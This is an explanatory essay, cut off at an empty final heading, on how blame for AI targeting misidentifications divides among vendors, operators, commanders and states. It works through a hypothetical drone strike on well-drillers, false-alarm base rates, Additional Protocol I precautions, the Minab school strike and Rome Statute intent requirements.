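# Who Is to Blame When an AI System Misidentifies a Target: Vendor, Operator or Commander

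## What is an AI misidentification, and who stands behind it?

An AI misidentification occurs when an AI system makes or passes on a wrong judgement about what or who something is, and people act on it. Software may label a school as a barracks, an airliner as an attacker or a pedestrian as an unknown object, and someone may die as a result. Blame can then fall on at least three parties: the vendor, which designed, trained or supplied the system; the operator, who used it at the moment of action; and the commander, who ordered or approved its use and set the conditions for it. The law of war, criminal law, product liability law and moral philosophy have different rules for dividing blame among these parties.

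In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone circles above a road outside a town. A truck passes below with a drilling rig folded flat on its back, on its way to dig a village well. The software draws a box around the truck and labels it "launcher", with the figure 91%. An analyst looks at the image for forty seconds and confirms the label, an officer approves a strike, and a missile kills the two well-drillers in the cab.

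### From the sensor to the strike

Real targeting follows much the same order. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes US Army exercises in which soldiers locate possible targets, rule out the unlawful ones, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire.

The commander sends the drone over that road, which determines which vehicles pass in front of the camera. The operator picks the altitude and the angle. Months earlier, the vendor chose the images that trained the software, and these may not match the view from the drone. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) describes a US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor,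 looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time.

A perception system, software that turns sensor data into labels such as "truck" or "launcher", can only choose from a list of classes. The vendor draws up the list, often to a military customer's specification. If the list has no entry for drilling rigs, the system cannot label one correctly, however careful the operator is. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, warns that engineers who spend most of their time on military targets, and little on protected objects, will build systems that give civilians no priority. Some decisions about targets are therefore made during design, long before deployment, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. The commander still has to decide whether software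 with this list is suitable for the area where it will be used.

A decision-support system, which proposes or ranks options such as targets and leaves the decision to a person, may then combine the label with other data. Suppose it attaches an intercepted enemy radio call to the truck because the call came from roughly the same spot. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives a harmless example in which an AI agent treats a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera tracker's reading of 38 mph as coming from the same vehicle. Merging saves the analyst time when it is correct, but after a wrong merger the analyst sees one truck with two pieces of evidence against it and may not know that there were two objects. Davidovic argues that agents built on language models take over so much interpretation at this stage that human judgement there loses its effect, but concedes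 that it is unclear how far militaries have got with them.

Other data come from stored files. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the military's target databases, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Defense One (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, checks such databases against open sources to generate targets. Arguments about vendor and operator rarely mention the supplier of the data, though a bad entry can cause a misidentification even when both do their work well.

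The 91% on the screen is a score computed by the software, and it may not be the probability that the truck is a launcher. In the Air Force test, the program's stated confidence was 90%, but Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The vendor decides how the software computes the score and whether the screen shows a number, a colour or nothing. Someone at the vendor or in the military also sets the threshold, the score above which a box appears.

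CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how a person checks the American system's output. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video, a yellow box marks each one, and the operator confirms the label, rejects it or looks again. The commander has already limited the time for each check by setting the number of analysts and targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, CSIS notes, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. The "vendor" here is also several organisations. Palantir integrates the software, a government agency has produced computer-vision models for it, and Anthropic has supplied the language model.

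An officer authorized to approve strikes decides next, often with a legal adviser who considers whether the target is lawful and how many civilians the strike may harm. The adviser works from the same label and the same 91%. An adviser who asks what else looks like a launcher from above may stop the strike. Otherwise, the adviser's legal reasoning will be sound but based on a misidentified target.

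The last step is the release of the weapon. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan's 2026 article for the defence publisher Janes, reports that parts of Palantir's platform can run so that the system connects sensor to weapon once an operator approves a target. A commander who chooses that arrangement combines approval and release into one act, and removes a moment when somebody might have noticed the drill.

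The state stands behind all these people. It buys the system, writes the rules for its use and answers under international law for what its forces do. The *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that states must carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, and should do the same for decision-support systems that affect how forces use weapons. It also says that the duty to obey the law of war falls on the humans who use a system, never on the system itself.

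### Four kinds of error

The well-drillers died because of a false alarm, in which the software reported a harmless object as a target. Other errors can also cause deaths, and different people can be responsible for them.

A missed object is something real that the software fails to report. If the software misses a launcher, the enemy may later use that launcher to shell a city. The software can also miss civilians. If it draws no box around children beside a road, an officer may believe the road is empty and approve a strike that kills them.

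A wrong-class error occurs when the software finds an object but gives it the wrong label, such as "troop carrier" for an ambulance. If the only labels are "launcher" and "not a launcher", every wrong class is also a false alarm or a miss. With twenty labels, the software can choose the wrong class without making either of those errors. If it labels an army fuel tanker a tank, for example, it has still found a lawful target, but a strike will cause a far bigger fire than anyone planned for.

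Sometimes the software reads everything correctly but the record is out of date. For example, the coordinates may match a database entry for a barracks that became a school ten years ago. Press accounts of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, describe this kind of error. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had stood inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Retraining the perception system would not fix such an error. The people to question are those who maintain the database and those who allowed a strike based on such an old entry.

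In a decision-support system, none of these errors does harm by itself. As Blanchard and Bruun stress, a person has to accept the false output and act on it, whereas an autonomous weapon can go from a false label to an attack with nobody in between. This is why the operator attracts so much of the blame, and why it matters how often the labels on the operator's screen are right.

### What a flag is worth

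Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use the road in a week and that 20 of them are launchers. The system detects 95% of launchers and has a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly labels 5% of harmless vehicles as targets. It therefore flags 19 of the 20 launchers and 49 of the 980 harmless vehicles. Of the 68 flags the analyst receives, 19 are correct, or about 28%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to systems that flag people. Write π for the share of launchers among all vehicles (the base rate), s for the share of launchers that the system detects, and q for the false alarm rate. Then:

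share of flags that are right = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Here that is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 0.28. The vendor can measure s and q, at least under test conditions, but π depends on which road the commander picks. If 200 of 1,000 vehicles on the road are launchers, 83% of the software's launcher identifications are correct, but if only 2 are, less than 4% are correct. So even if the vendor reports its test results honestly, a commander can make the system nearly worthless by sending the drone where launchers are rare.

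The term "false alarm rate" also has two meanings, which makes the problem worse. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that recognises targets in radar images, defines it as above, as the share of harmless objects that are flagged. But *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found published work in its own field that uses the term for the share of flags that are wrong. In the example, the first figure is 5% and the second is 72%. Even if a brochure is truthful, a commander who reads "5% false alarms" in it and concludes that one flag in twenty is wrong will underestimate the share of wrong flags by a factor of fourteen.

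If someone raises the threshold so that the system detects 80% of launchers with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it flags 16 launchers and about 5 harmless vehicles, and about 77% of its flags are right. Four launchers now go undetected, up from one at the earlier setting. The analyst sees about 44 fewer harmless vehicles, or roughly fifteen for each additional launcher missed. The software can't determine whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on what a launcher will do if it gets through and what happens to a harmless truck after it is flagged. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing how to divide the risk between the people in the trucks and the people within the launchers' range.

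*Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019), a paper on radar, leaves the choice of threshold to the radar operator. In an AI system that an army has bought, the threshold may be a default that an engineer picked years earlier, and the analyst may not know it exists.

The threshold also determines how many wrong flags the analyst has to catch. If the analyst spots nine in ten of them and never rejects a real launcher, about 5 harmless vehicles still go forward for approval under the loose threshold, the same number that the strict threshold lets through with no analyst. The case for the loose threshold therefore depends on the analyst being that accurate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, is a reason to doubt that.

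### Five meanings of "responsible"

People who disagree about who is responsible for the well-drillers' deaths are often using "responsible" in different senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish these senses in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

One sense of responsibility is merely causal. Porter and colleagues define a cause as a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. This test is very easy to meet. The vendor, the analyst, the officer and the software all caused the death, and so did the driver, by choosing that road. Porter and colleagues hold, however, that the software cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

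Duties are a separate matter, and they exist before anything goes wrong. The analyst has a duty to check the image, and somebody should have a duty to check the age of the records. *What's my role?* (2024) lists ways this can fail: nobody has the duty, two people have it, or nobody told the person who has it. Porter and colleagues add that people must be able to carry out the duties they hold. An instruction to "verify every target" fails that test if the analyst has forty seconds and no second source.

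A person deserves blame for a result only if they helped cause it, could have acted differently, could have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or of the care people owe one another. Ignorance is often an excuse. Devitt holds that someone who received poor information is not to blame unless their own actions kept better information away. On this view, an analyst who trusted a badly calibrated 91% confidence score may be excused, but an analyst who switched off the second video feed to save time is not, and neither is a vendor's manager who saw the poor test results and left them out of the manual.

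A person or company can owe damages without being to blame. A negligence claim requires a duty, a breach of it and a resulting harm. But strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, and an employer can owe damages for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* notes that the kind of liability employers bear can arise without any causal contribution from the party held liable. These claims are consistent if someone other than the liable party can have caused the harm.

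Finally, a person may have to account for a decision. The officer who approved the strike should have to explain why, but that doesn't mean the officer is to blame, since the reasons may turn out to be good.

Different bodies deal with these matters. Criminal courts decide whether a person committed a crime, which normally requires a mental element (intent, knowledge or recklessness) as well as the act. Civil courts decide who owes damages. Military discipline handles breaches of duty inside the force, so superiors can reprimand or demote an analyst who skipped a required check even if no court convicts. Safety investigators look for causes, and the law may limit them to that. Under the US regulation in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, does not conduct its inquiries to determine anyone's rights,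 liabilities or blame. Families, newspapers and the people in the chain assign moral blame themselves, without a court and usually before the other inquiries finish.

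## What must be checked before an attack?

The deaths of the two well-drillers do not by themselves show that anyone broke the law of war. Nasu (2025), an international lawyer, similarly writes that destroyed civilian homes do not always prove an unlawful attack. A lawyer examining the strike on the truck would want to know what people checked before they fired, and what else they could have checked in the time they had.

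### The duties, and whom they bind

Most of the rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only attacks, so it plausibly covers the people who maintain a target database or choose which road a drone watches.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) obliges anyone who plans an attack, or decides on one, to do "everything feasible" to check that its target is a military objective. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. By this test, a rocket launcher qualifies because of its nature, while a rig on its way to dig a village well is a civilian object.

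The duty to check continues after an attack is approved. Under Article 57(2)(b), forces must call off or pause an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This paragraph does not mention planners, so it also covers the crew about to release the weapon. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it recorded its understanding that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. On that reading, an analyst who notices the drill after approval but cannot abort the strike does not breach 57(2)(b), but would still struggle to show constant care if they told nobody.

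Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), if attackers are in doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is in military use, they must presume that it is not. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine, long before any attack, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

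More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy West Point, Arthur van Coller recalls that the United States considered the treaty "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". These states are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) matches the duties in Article 57 to Rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, likewise treats Article 57 and the definition in Article 52(2) as custom that applies to the United States. Lawyers disagree more about the presumptions and about whether custom requires weapons reviews, which the United States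 conducts under its own policy.

### What "feasible" means

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The wording comes from weapons protocols of 1980, and the ICRC and the US Department of Defense both use it. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the circumstances that the department's *Law of War Manual* lists as affecting what is reasonable when assessing a target include the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. The Manual uses "feasible precautions" where the Protocol often has "all feasible precautions", and two members of Congress complained that dropping the "all" lowers the standard.

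Lawyers judge such decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. This standard comes partly from a 1948 judgment at Nuremberg, in which an American tribunal cleared General Lothar Rendulic of criminal responsibility for laying waste to northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the tribunal judged the situation as it had appeared to him. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal put more weight on reasonableness in its judgment on Stanislav Galić, the general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. It held that forces may not attack a person when someone in the attacker's circumstances, with the same information, could not reasonably believe that the person is a combatant.

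The standard rules out judging a commander in hindsight, but it does not protect one who avoided finding things out. The ICRC holds that commanders must weigh the information they already have and do everything feasible to obtain whatever else they need.

In the well-drillers' case, the analyst had forty seconds. The analyst could not change that limit and may have had no time to check other imagery. The commander had partly chosen it by setting the number of analysts and the number of roads to watch. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Its paper does not address decision-support systems, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a force causes its own shortage of time when it sends its analysts more flags than they can check.

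However, the Manual also affirms that the law of war does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflict. If a supposed launcher is raising its rockets towards a city, even forty seconds of checking may be too long. But this truck was driving along a road with its rig folded flat, and the officer would probably have lost little by following it for another ten minutes.

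### Using an AI label as evidence

In its April 2025 submission to the UN, which also covers weapons reviews, the ICRC accepts that decision-support systems can reduce harm, for instance by alerting forces to the presence of civilians. It says a person must still determine whether the target is lawful. Users must cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence and must never make it the sole basis for a legal assessment. The ICRC also recommends that armed forces deliberately slow down at certain points and suspend a system when reliability problems emerge.

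Some lawyers read Article 57 as requiring an analysis, but not requiring that a human perform it. On their reading, a machine might one day satisfy the rule as well as an officer could. The ICRC disagrees, saying that forces cannot delegate these judgements to a machine.

Its recommendations on decision support are not binding, and no treaty on the subject is close. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the first UN meeting on the topic, held in Geneva in June 2026. Participants reached no consensus on new measures, Russia opposed any binding ones, and the United States did not attend. For now, military lawyers have to work out what the 1977 duties require of someone using an AI system that labels an object "launcher, 91%".

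The Protocol does not mention error rates, but the Manual's examples of feasible precautions include reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information that supports a target. For an AI label, that means finding out how often the system's labels are wrong and under what conditions the vendor tested them. The ICRC is stricter about autonomous weapons. If a user activates one without knowing whether objects other than enemy vehicles could trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate and compares it to blind firing.

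Having an analyst confirm each label is a check on the software, but it adds little if the analyst cannot tell a folded drilling rig from a launcher on the screen. The officer is then in effect relying on the software, and needs to know how well it works at the altitude and angle being used. A commander can rely on staff who know the false alarm rate. But a commander who never asked whether anyone had tested the system from overhead would find it hard to argue that the unit did everything feasible.

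The Article 36 review matters because most units cannot run such tests themselves. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider automation bias as well as the software, and to repeat the review when a force modifies the system or uses it in a new way. It also wants developers to record the limits of their testing and make them available to users. If the review notes that the vendor tested only oblique images, but the note stays in a ministry's files, the officer approving the strike won't know of a weakness the state has already identified.

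**Automated rechecks.** If the system can point a second sensor at the truck and return a new label in four seconds, it would be hard to call the recheck impracticable. A commander who left it switched off would need a good reason, such as a launcher about to fire.

A second check is useful only if it can catch the first one's errors. In the earlier example, the system flagged 68 vehicles as launchers and was right about 19. If a second sensor had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, about 18 launchers and two or three harmless vehicles would pass both checks, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags would be right. Rerunning the same model on the same image would probably repeat all 49 false alarms, so it would hardly count toward the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, however fast it is.

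An army that has a second sensor must use it, while a poorer force without one has no such duty, because feasibility has always depended on what the attacker has. One could object that this punishes armies for buying good equipment, but the opposite rule would allow an army to own a safeguard and leave it unused.

A recheck also affects the duty to cancel. Suppose the second label reads "drilling rig" and appears after approval, on a screen that nobody is watching. The crew could argue that the error never became apparent to anyone who could act on it, and that may excuse them. This defence is weaker for whoever decided where the warning would appear, because the ICRC expects forces to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

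**Confidence scores and doubt.** Even a well-calibrated confidence score resolves only part of the legal question. A score of "91% launcher" describes what an object looks like. That is nearly enough to classify a launcher as a military objective, because launchers are military objectives by nature. It helps very little with a house in which soldiers may be sleeping, because the house's status depends on who is using it and for what. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection will erode if states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment.

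Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty, arguing that it does not reflect how forces choose targets. Such a threshold might permit an attack at 95% certainty and forbid it at 94%. The Manual also has no fixed standard of proof. Under its approach, a reasonable officer would accept more doubt about a vehicle that may be seconds from shelling a city than about one parked in a field.

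The United States changed its position on doubtful targets in 2023. The first edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, from 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, and argued that such a presumption might encourage defenders to mix soldiers with civilians. The 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. That information must be more than speculation, and the Manual gives the example that it is not enough for a man to be of military age.

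The revised text still lets commanders attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol is stricter about people. It says that forces should treat anyone whose status seems doubtful as a civilian, and not attack them, until further information is available. The British position is between these two, because it applies the rule only when the doubt is substantial.

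Van Coller's survey of the debate shows that the change left some reformers and some sceptics dissatisfied. Geoffrey Corn objected that a presumption has little value unless someone specifies how much information rebuts it. Brian Cox, another critic, noted that some doubt almost always exists in targeting. Michael Schmitt welcomed the revision, arguing that attackers must positively conclude that the target is military but need not be certain. Van Coller would drop "presume" and tell soldiers to treat a doubtful target as civilian while they look for more information. This version is probably the most useful for the analyst, who would know from it what to do next.

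No rule sets a maximum age for target data. Article 52(2) refers to the circumstances at the time, so an accurate record from last year proves only what the object was then. The Manual recommends reviewing approved targets "at reasonable intervals" and whenever new information warrants it. A reasonable interval must depend on how quickly the object can change and how easily someone can look again. A label on a moving truck may be out of date within minutes if the drone loses sight of it, while a record of a concrete runway may stay accurate for months, though aircraft and people on it come and go.

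Just Security's analysis applies this reasoning to Minab. It finds that relying on years-old data is hard to reconcile with the requirement to do "everything feasible" when the target is a fixed building, the attacker can observe the area, and ordinary satellite images show the civilian use. Software makes such reliance even harder to excuse, because a computer can easily compare the date of a database entry with the date of the latest image, and a force could require that comparison before any old entry reaches an analyst.

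Misidentifying a target also distorts the proportionality assessment, in which the officer must judge before a strike whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that forces must take constant care and exhaust precautions before and during that assessment. If the file wrongly describes the truck as a launcher with two soldiers in it, an officer who calculates correctly from that file will still estimate zero civilian deaths.

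### When everyone checked and was still wrong

Even when the second sensor agrees and the records are up to date, a force may attack a truck that turns out to be a drilling rig. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacking state has then breached the rule of distinction, which allows forces to direct attacks only at military objectives.

On the objective view, which is the starting point of Just Security's analysis, a strike is unlawful if its target is not actually a military objective. A sincere but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful, though it may reduce or remove the attacker's culpability. The drillers did nothing to bring the risk on themselves, so it also seems unfair to leave their families with the whole loss because the attacker's mistake was understandable.

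The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief satisfies the rule. The Protocol's wording gives this view some support, since it forbids making civilians "the object of attack", and an officer who aims at what looks like a launcher has arguably not made well-drillers the object of attack. Article 57 also supports it, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and it would be odd to find a force in breach after it had done so.

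After Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic separated two questions that people tend to confuse: whether a mistake of fact can excuse lethal force at all, and whether the mistake must be reasonable as well as honest. *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022), a thesis on the same disaster, compares four fields of international law and finds their treatment of such mistakes fragmented. The American position requires the mistake to be both honest and reasonable. An officer who sincerely trusted the 91% but ignored a report about drilling crews in the area would not meet that standard.

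The two views therefore differ less in practice than they seem to. They lead to different results only when an attacker took care and still made a mistake. When the attacker was careless, there is a breach under both views, because failing to verify a target violates Article 57 whatever anyone believed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies this reasoning to Minab, calling the reported findings a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

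AI could make mistakes by careful officers more common, or at least make their number easier to predict. Imagine a campaign of 1,000 strikes in which officers are 95% sure of each target, and that confidence is accurate. About fifty strikes will hit the wrong target. Each belief was reasonable, so on the US view there may be no breach of distinction in any of the fifty, even though planners could have predicted the total. On the objective view, the state is responsible for all of them. A defender of the US view can reply that a predictable pattern of errors changes what is reasonable. If the system keeps mislabelling drilling rigs as targets, for example, officers can no longer reasonably trust that label. But this reply doesn't cover errors that occur at random. The objective view therefore seems the better basis for deciding whether the state should compensate the victims' families, but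 it is a poor basis for condemning an officer who did everything the job required.

### Who planned, who decided, and who answers

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland at first accepted this duty only for commanders of battalions or larger units, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. Modern targeting spreads the work among more people. In discussing American practice, Just Security's analysis assigns some responsibility for verification to targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander who approves the strike, even when an intelligence agency supplied the data. In the well-drillers' case, the officer decided on the attack, and the analyst who confirmed the label arguably helped to plan it.

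The vendor normally neither planned nor decided on the attack. Its engineers finished their work months earlier, knew nothing of this road, truck or strike, and had no power to order or stop it. Their work shaped many later attacks, but the treaty refers to "an attack", and a general influence on attacks is hard to fit within that wording. However, vendor staff who sit in the operations room and adjust thresholds or nominate targets during the fighting may well be planning an attack, whatever the contract calls their job. The ICRC addresses developers separately from users in its recommendations, and its *Frequently asked questions* urges technology companies to avoid contributing to violations and to reduce the risks their products pose to civilians, but this guidance does not make an ordinary supplier a party to the decision.

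When someone breaches these duties, international law holds the state responsible first. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation "if the case demands". The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it is still bound by the principle because it accepted nearly identical words in the Hague Convention of 1907. Under the general rules on attribution published in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, a soldier's official acts count as acts of the state even when the soldier exceeds orders. A contractor's acts also count if the state has empowered the contractor to exercise governmental authority, or if the contractor acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

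A state therefore cannot answer a claim over the drillers by blaming the vendor's bad training data, because the state chose and used the system. It can try to recover its money from the vendor under their contract. According to Human Rights Watch, the state owes full reparation, which can include rehabilitation as well as compensation. This may be hard to get, because such claims usually run from one state to another, and the families would need their own government to take up the case. If they sued the attacking state in their own courts instead, it would probably plead immunity.

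## When is a mistaken strike a crime, and whose?

A state can owe compensation for the well-drillers' deaths even if no individual committed a crime. To convict someone, a prosecutor must prove both a forbidden act and a mental element, and after a misidentification the mental element is usually missing. The analyst and the officer both thought they were destroying a rocket launcher. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, explains that when a person relies on an algorithm, there may be no human with the state of mind the crime requires.

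Courts have had no chance to settle when a mistaken strike involving AI is a crime, or who is responsible. Bo (2025) reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon system (AWS) or an AI targeting system. For now, the law has to come from treaties, judgments about snipers and militias, and scholars who disagree with one another.

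### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

The main offences are in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC). In international conflicts, Article 8(2)(b)(i) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in hostilities, and Article 8(2)(b)(ii) does the same for civilian objects. For civil wars, the treaty repeats the first offence but has no general version of the second, so a prosecutor would have to base the case on the two men in the cab rather than the truck.

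Under Article 30, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. In 2014, the ICC's appeals judges read these words strictly in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) cites that judgment for the rule that a person must be virtually certain of a future event.

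The officer who approved the strike meant to hit that truck but did not know it was civilian. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element, even if the mistake was unreasonable. The rules on the state's own breach are much stricter, because a mistake must be reasonable even under the lenient American position. An officer who foolishly but sincerely trusted the 91% may therefore have put the state in breach and still be innocent of this crime.

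An unreasonable mistake can still count as evidence against the officer. If the drill was plainly visible on the screen, a court may not believe that anyone took it for a launcher. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo explains that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the reported failures at Minab were so obvious that the people who chose the target could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. Just Security, relying on similar press accounts, concludes that an error caused by old database entries falls well short of intent if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school.

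On the facts reported so far, Just Security's argument about intent is the better one. Anyone who looked would have seen a school, which suggests that nobody looked, and failing to look is usually negligence. Bo's inference would be much stronger if investigators found a message showing that someone knew the entry was out of date and passed it on anyway.

Courts can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In its 2006 appeal judgment on Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) accepted that a weapon's indiscriminate character can help to show that civilians were the target. It referred to an earlier decision that had treated the use of a cluster-bomb warhead as such evidence. A prosecutor could try the same argument with targeting software that is wrong most of the time, provided the accused knew its error rate.

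### The commander who knows the error rate

Additional Protocol I has a lower threshold than the Rome Statute. Under Article 85(3), making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if it is done "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. According to *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY's summary of the trial judgment, "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. A reckless person sees a serious risk and goes ahead, while a negligent person fails to see a risk they should have seen. The prosecution must also show that the accused was aware that the victims were civilians. Where their status was in doubt, it must show that no reasonable person could have believed they were combatants.

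Suppose a commander knows that the software in the earlier road example flags 68 vehicles a week and that only 19 are launchers. The commander still removes the analyst's check and orders a strike on every flagged vehicle. Under the Galić test this commander is probably guilty, because they saw the risk and nobody could reasonably believe that a vehicle is a launcher when there is a 72% chance that it is harmless. The Rome Statute is harder to apply, because a 72% chance is far from virtual certainty and the commander hopes each time that the vehicle is a launcher.

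The prosecutor might respond that, taking all 68 strikes together, the commander can be practically certain that the unit has destroyed many harmless trucks. But this argument would also apply to careful officers. Even if they are 95% sure of each target, they can predict some wrong strikes over a long campaign, and the law of war does not treat every long campaign as a crime. To distinguish them from this commander, a court would have to ask whether someone trying to hit only military targets could have ordered each strike, which is close to asking whether the commander was reckless.

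Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) proposes reading the war crime of attacking civilians to cover recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law term for foreseeing a likely result and accepting it. This reading, she argues, better captures the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians.

The treaty leaves some room for Bo's proposal, since Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided". But Article 8 uses the word "intentionally", and Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Bo's own 2025 article cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that such crimes require direct intent. The proposal is therefore doubtful as a reading of the present text. It makes more sense as an amendment, because a commander who orders 68 strikes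 knowing that about 49 will hit harmless vehicles is hard to distinguish morally from one who does not care whom the missiles hit.

Bo concedes that even a prosecution under the lower standard, recklessness, would usually fail. She argues that in most cases where people and machines work together, the machine changes what the people can know. The analyst in the well-drillers' case saw only "launcher, 91%", which hid the danger. A commander who never asked for the test results saw no danger either. Recklessness covers a commander who read the report and carried on, but it covers one who never opened it only if a court finds that they left it closed because they suspected what was in it.

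Kevin Jon Heller, whose 2023 article prompted Bo's reply, sees little new in any of this. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and Heller argues that the responsibility gap for autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because machines will, in his view, misidentify fewer targets. Bo answers that nobody can make the comparison because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She adds that human and machine errors are often linked, as when the rest of the system makes a person's mistake inevitable.

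Heller is right that the excuse of honest mistake is much older than AI, but his comparison leaves out that armies can measure a program's error rate before they use it, which they rarely do for a tired sergeant. The resulting report can later be evidence of what a commander knew.

A mistake can also end before the harm occurs. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) discusses a hypothetical weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians, while its operator fails to suspend the attack. The post raises the question of whether it matters if the operator never noticed the risk or foresaw it and let the attack continue. In the well-drillers' case, the corrected label "drilling rig" might appear while the crew can still divert the missile. A crew member who reads it and does nothing is no longer mistaken.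 Criminal responsibility is still difficult to establish, because the crime consists of directing an attack and the Rome Statute has no general rule that treats failing to stop something as doing it.

Bo expects such omissions to matter more because people will increasingly supervise systems instead of aiming weapons. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines the even more basic question of whose act an autonomous weapon's attack is. This question largely does not arise with decision-support systems, since a person approves the target and a person fires.

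### When a commander answers for subordinates

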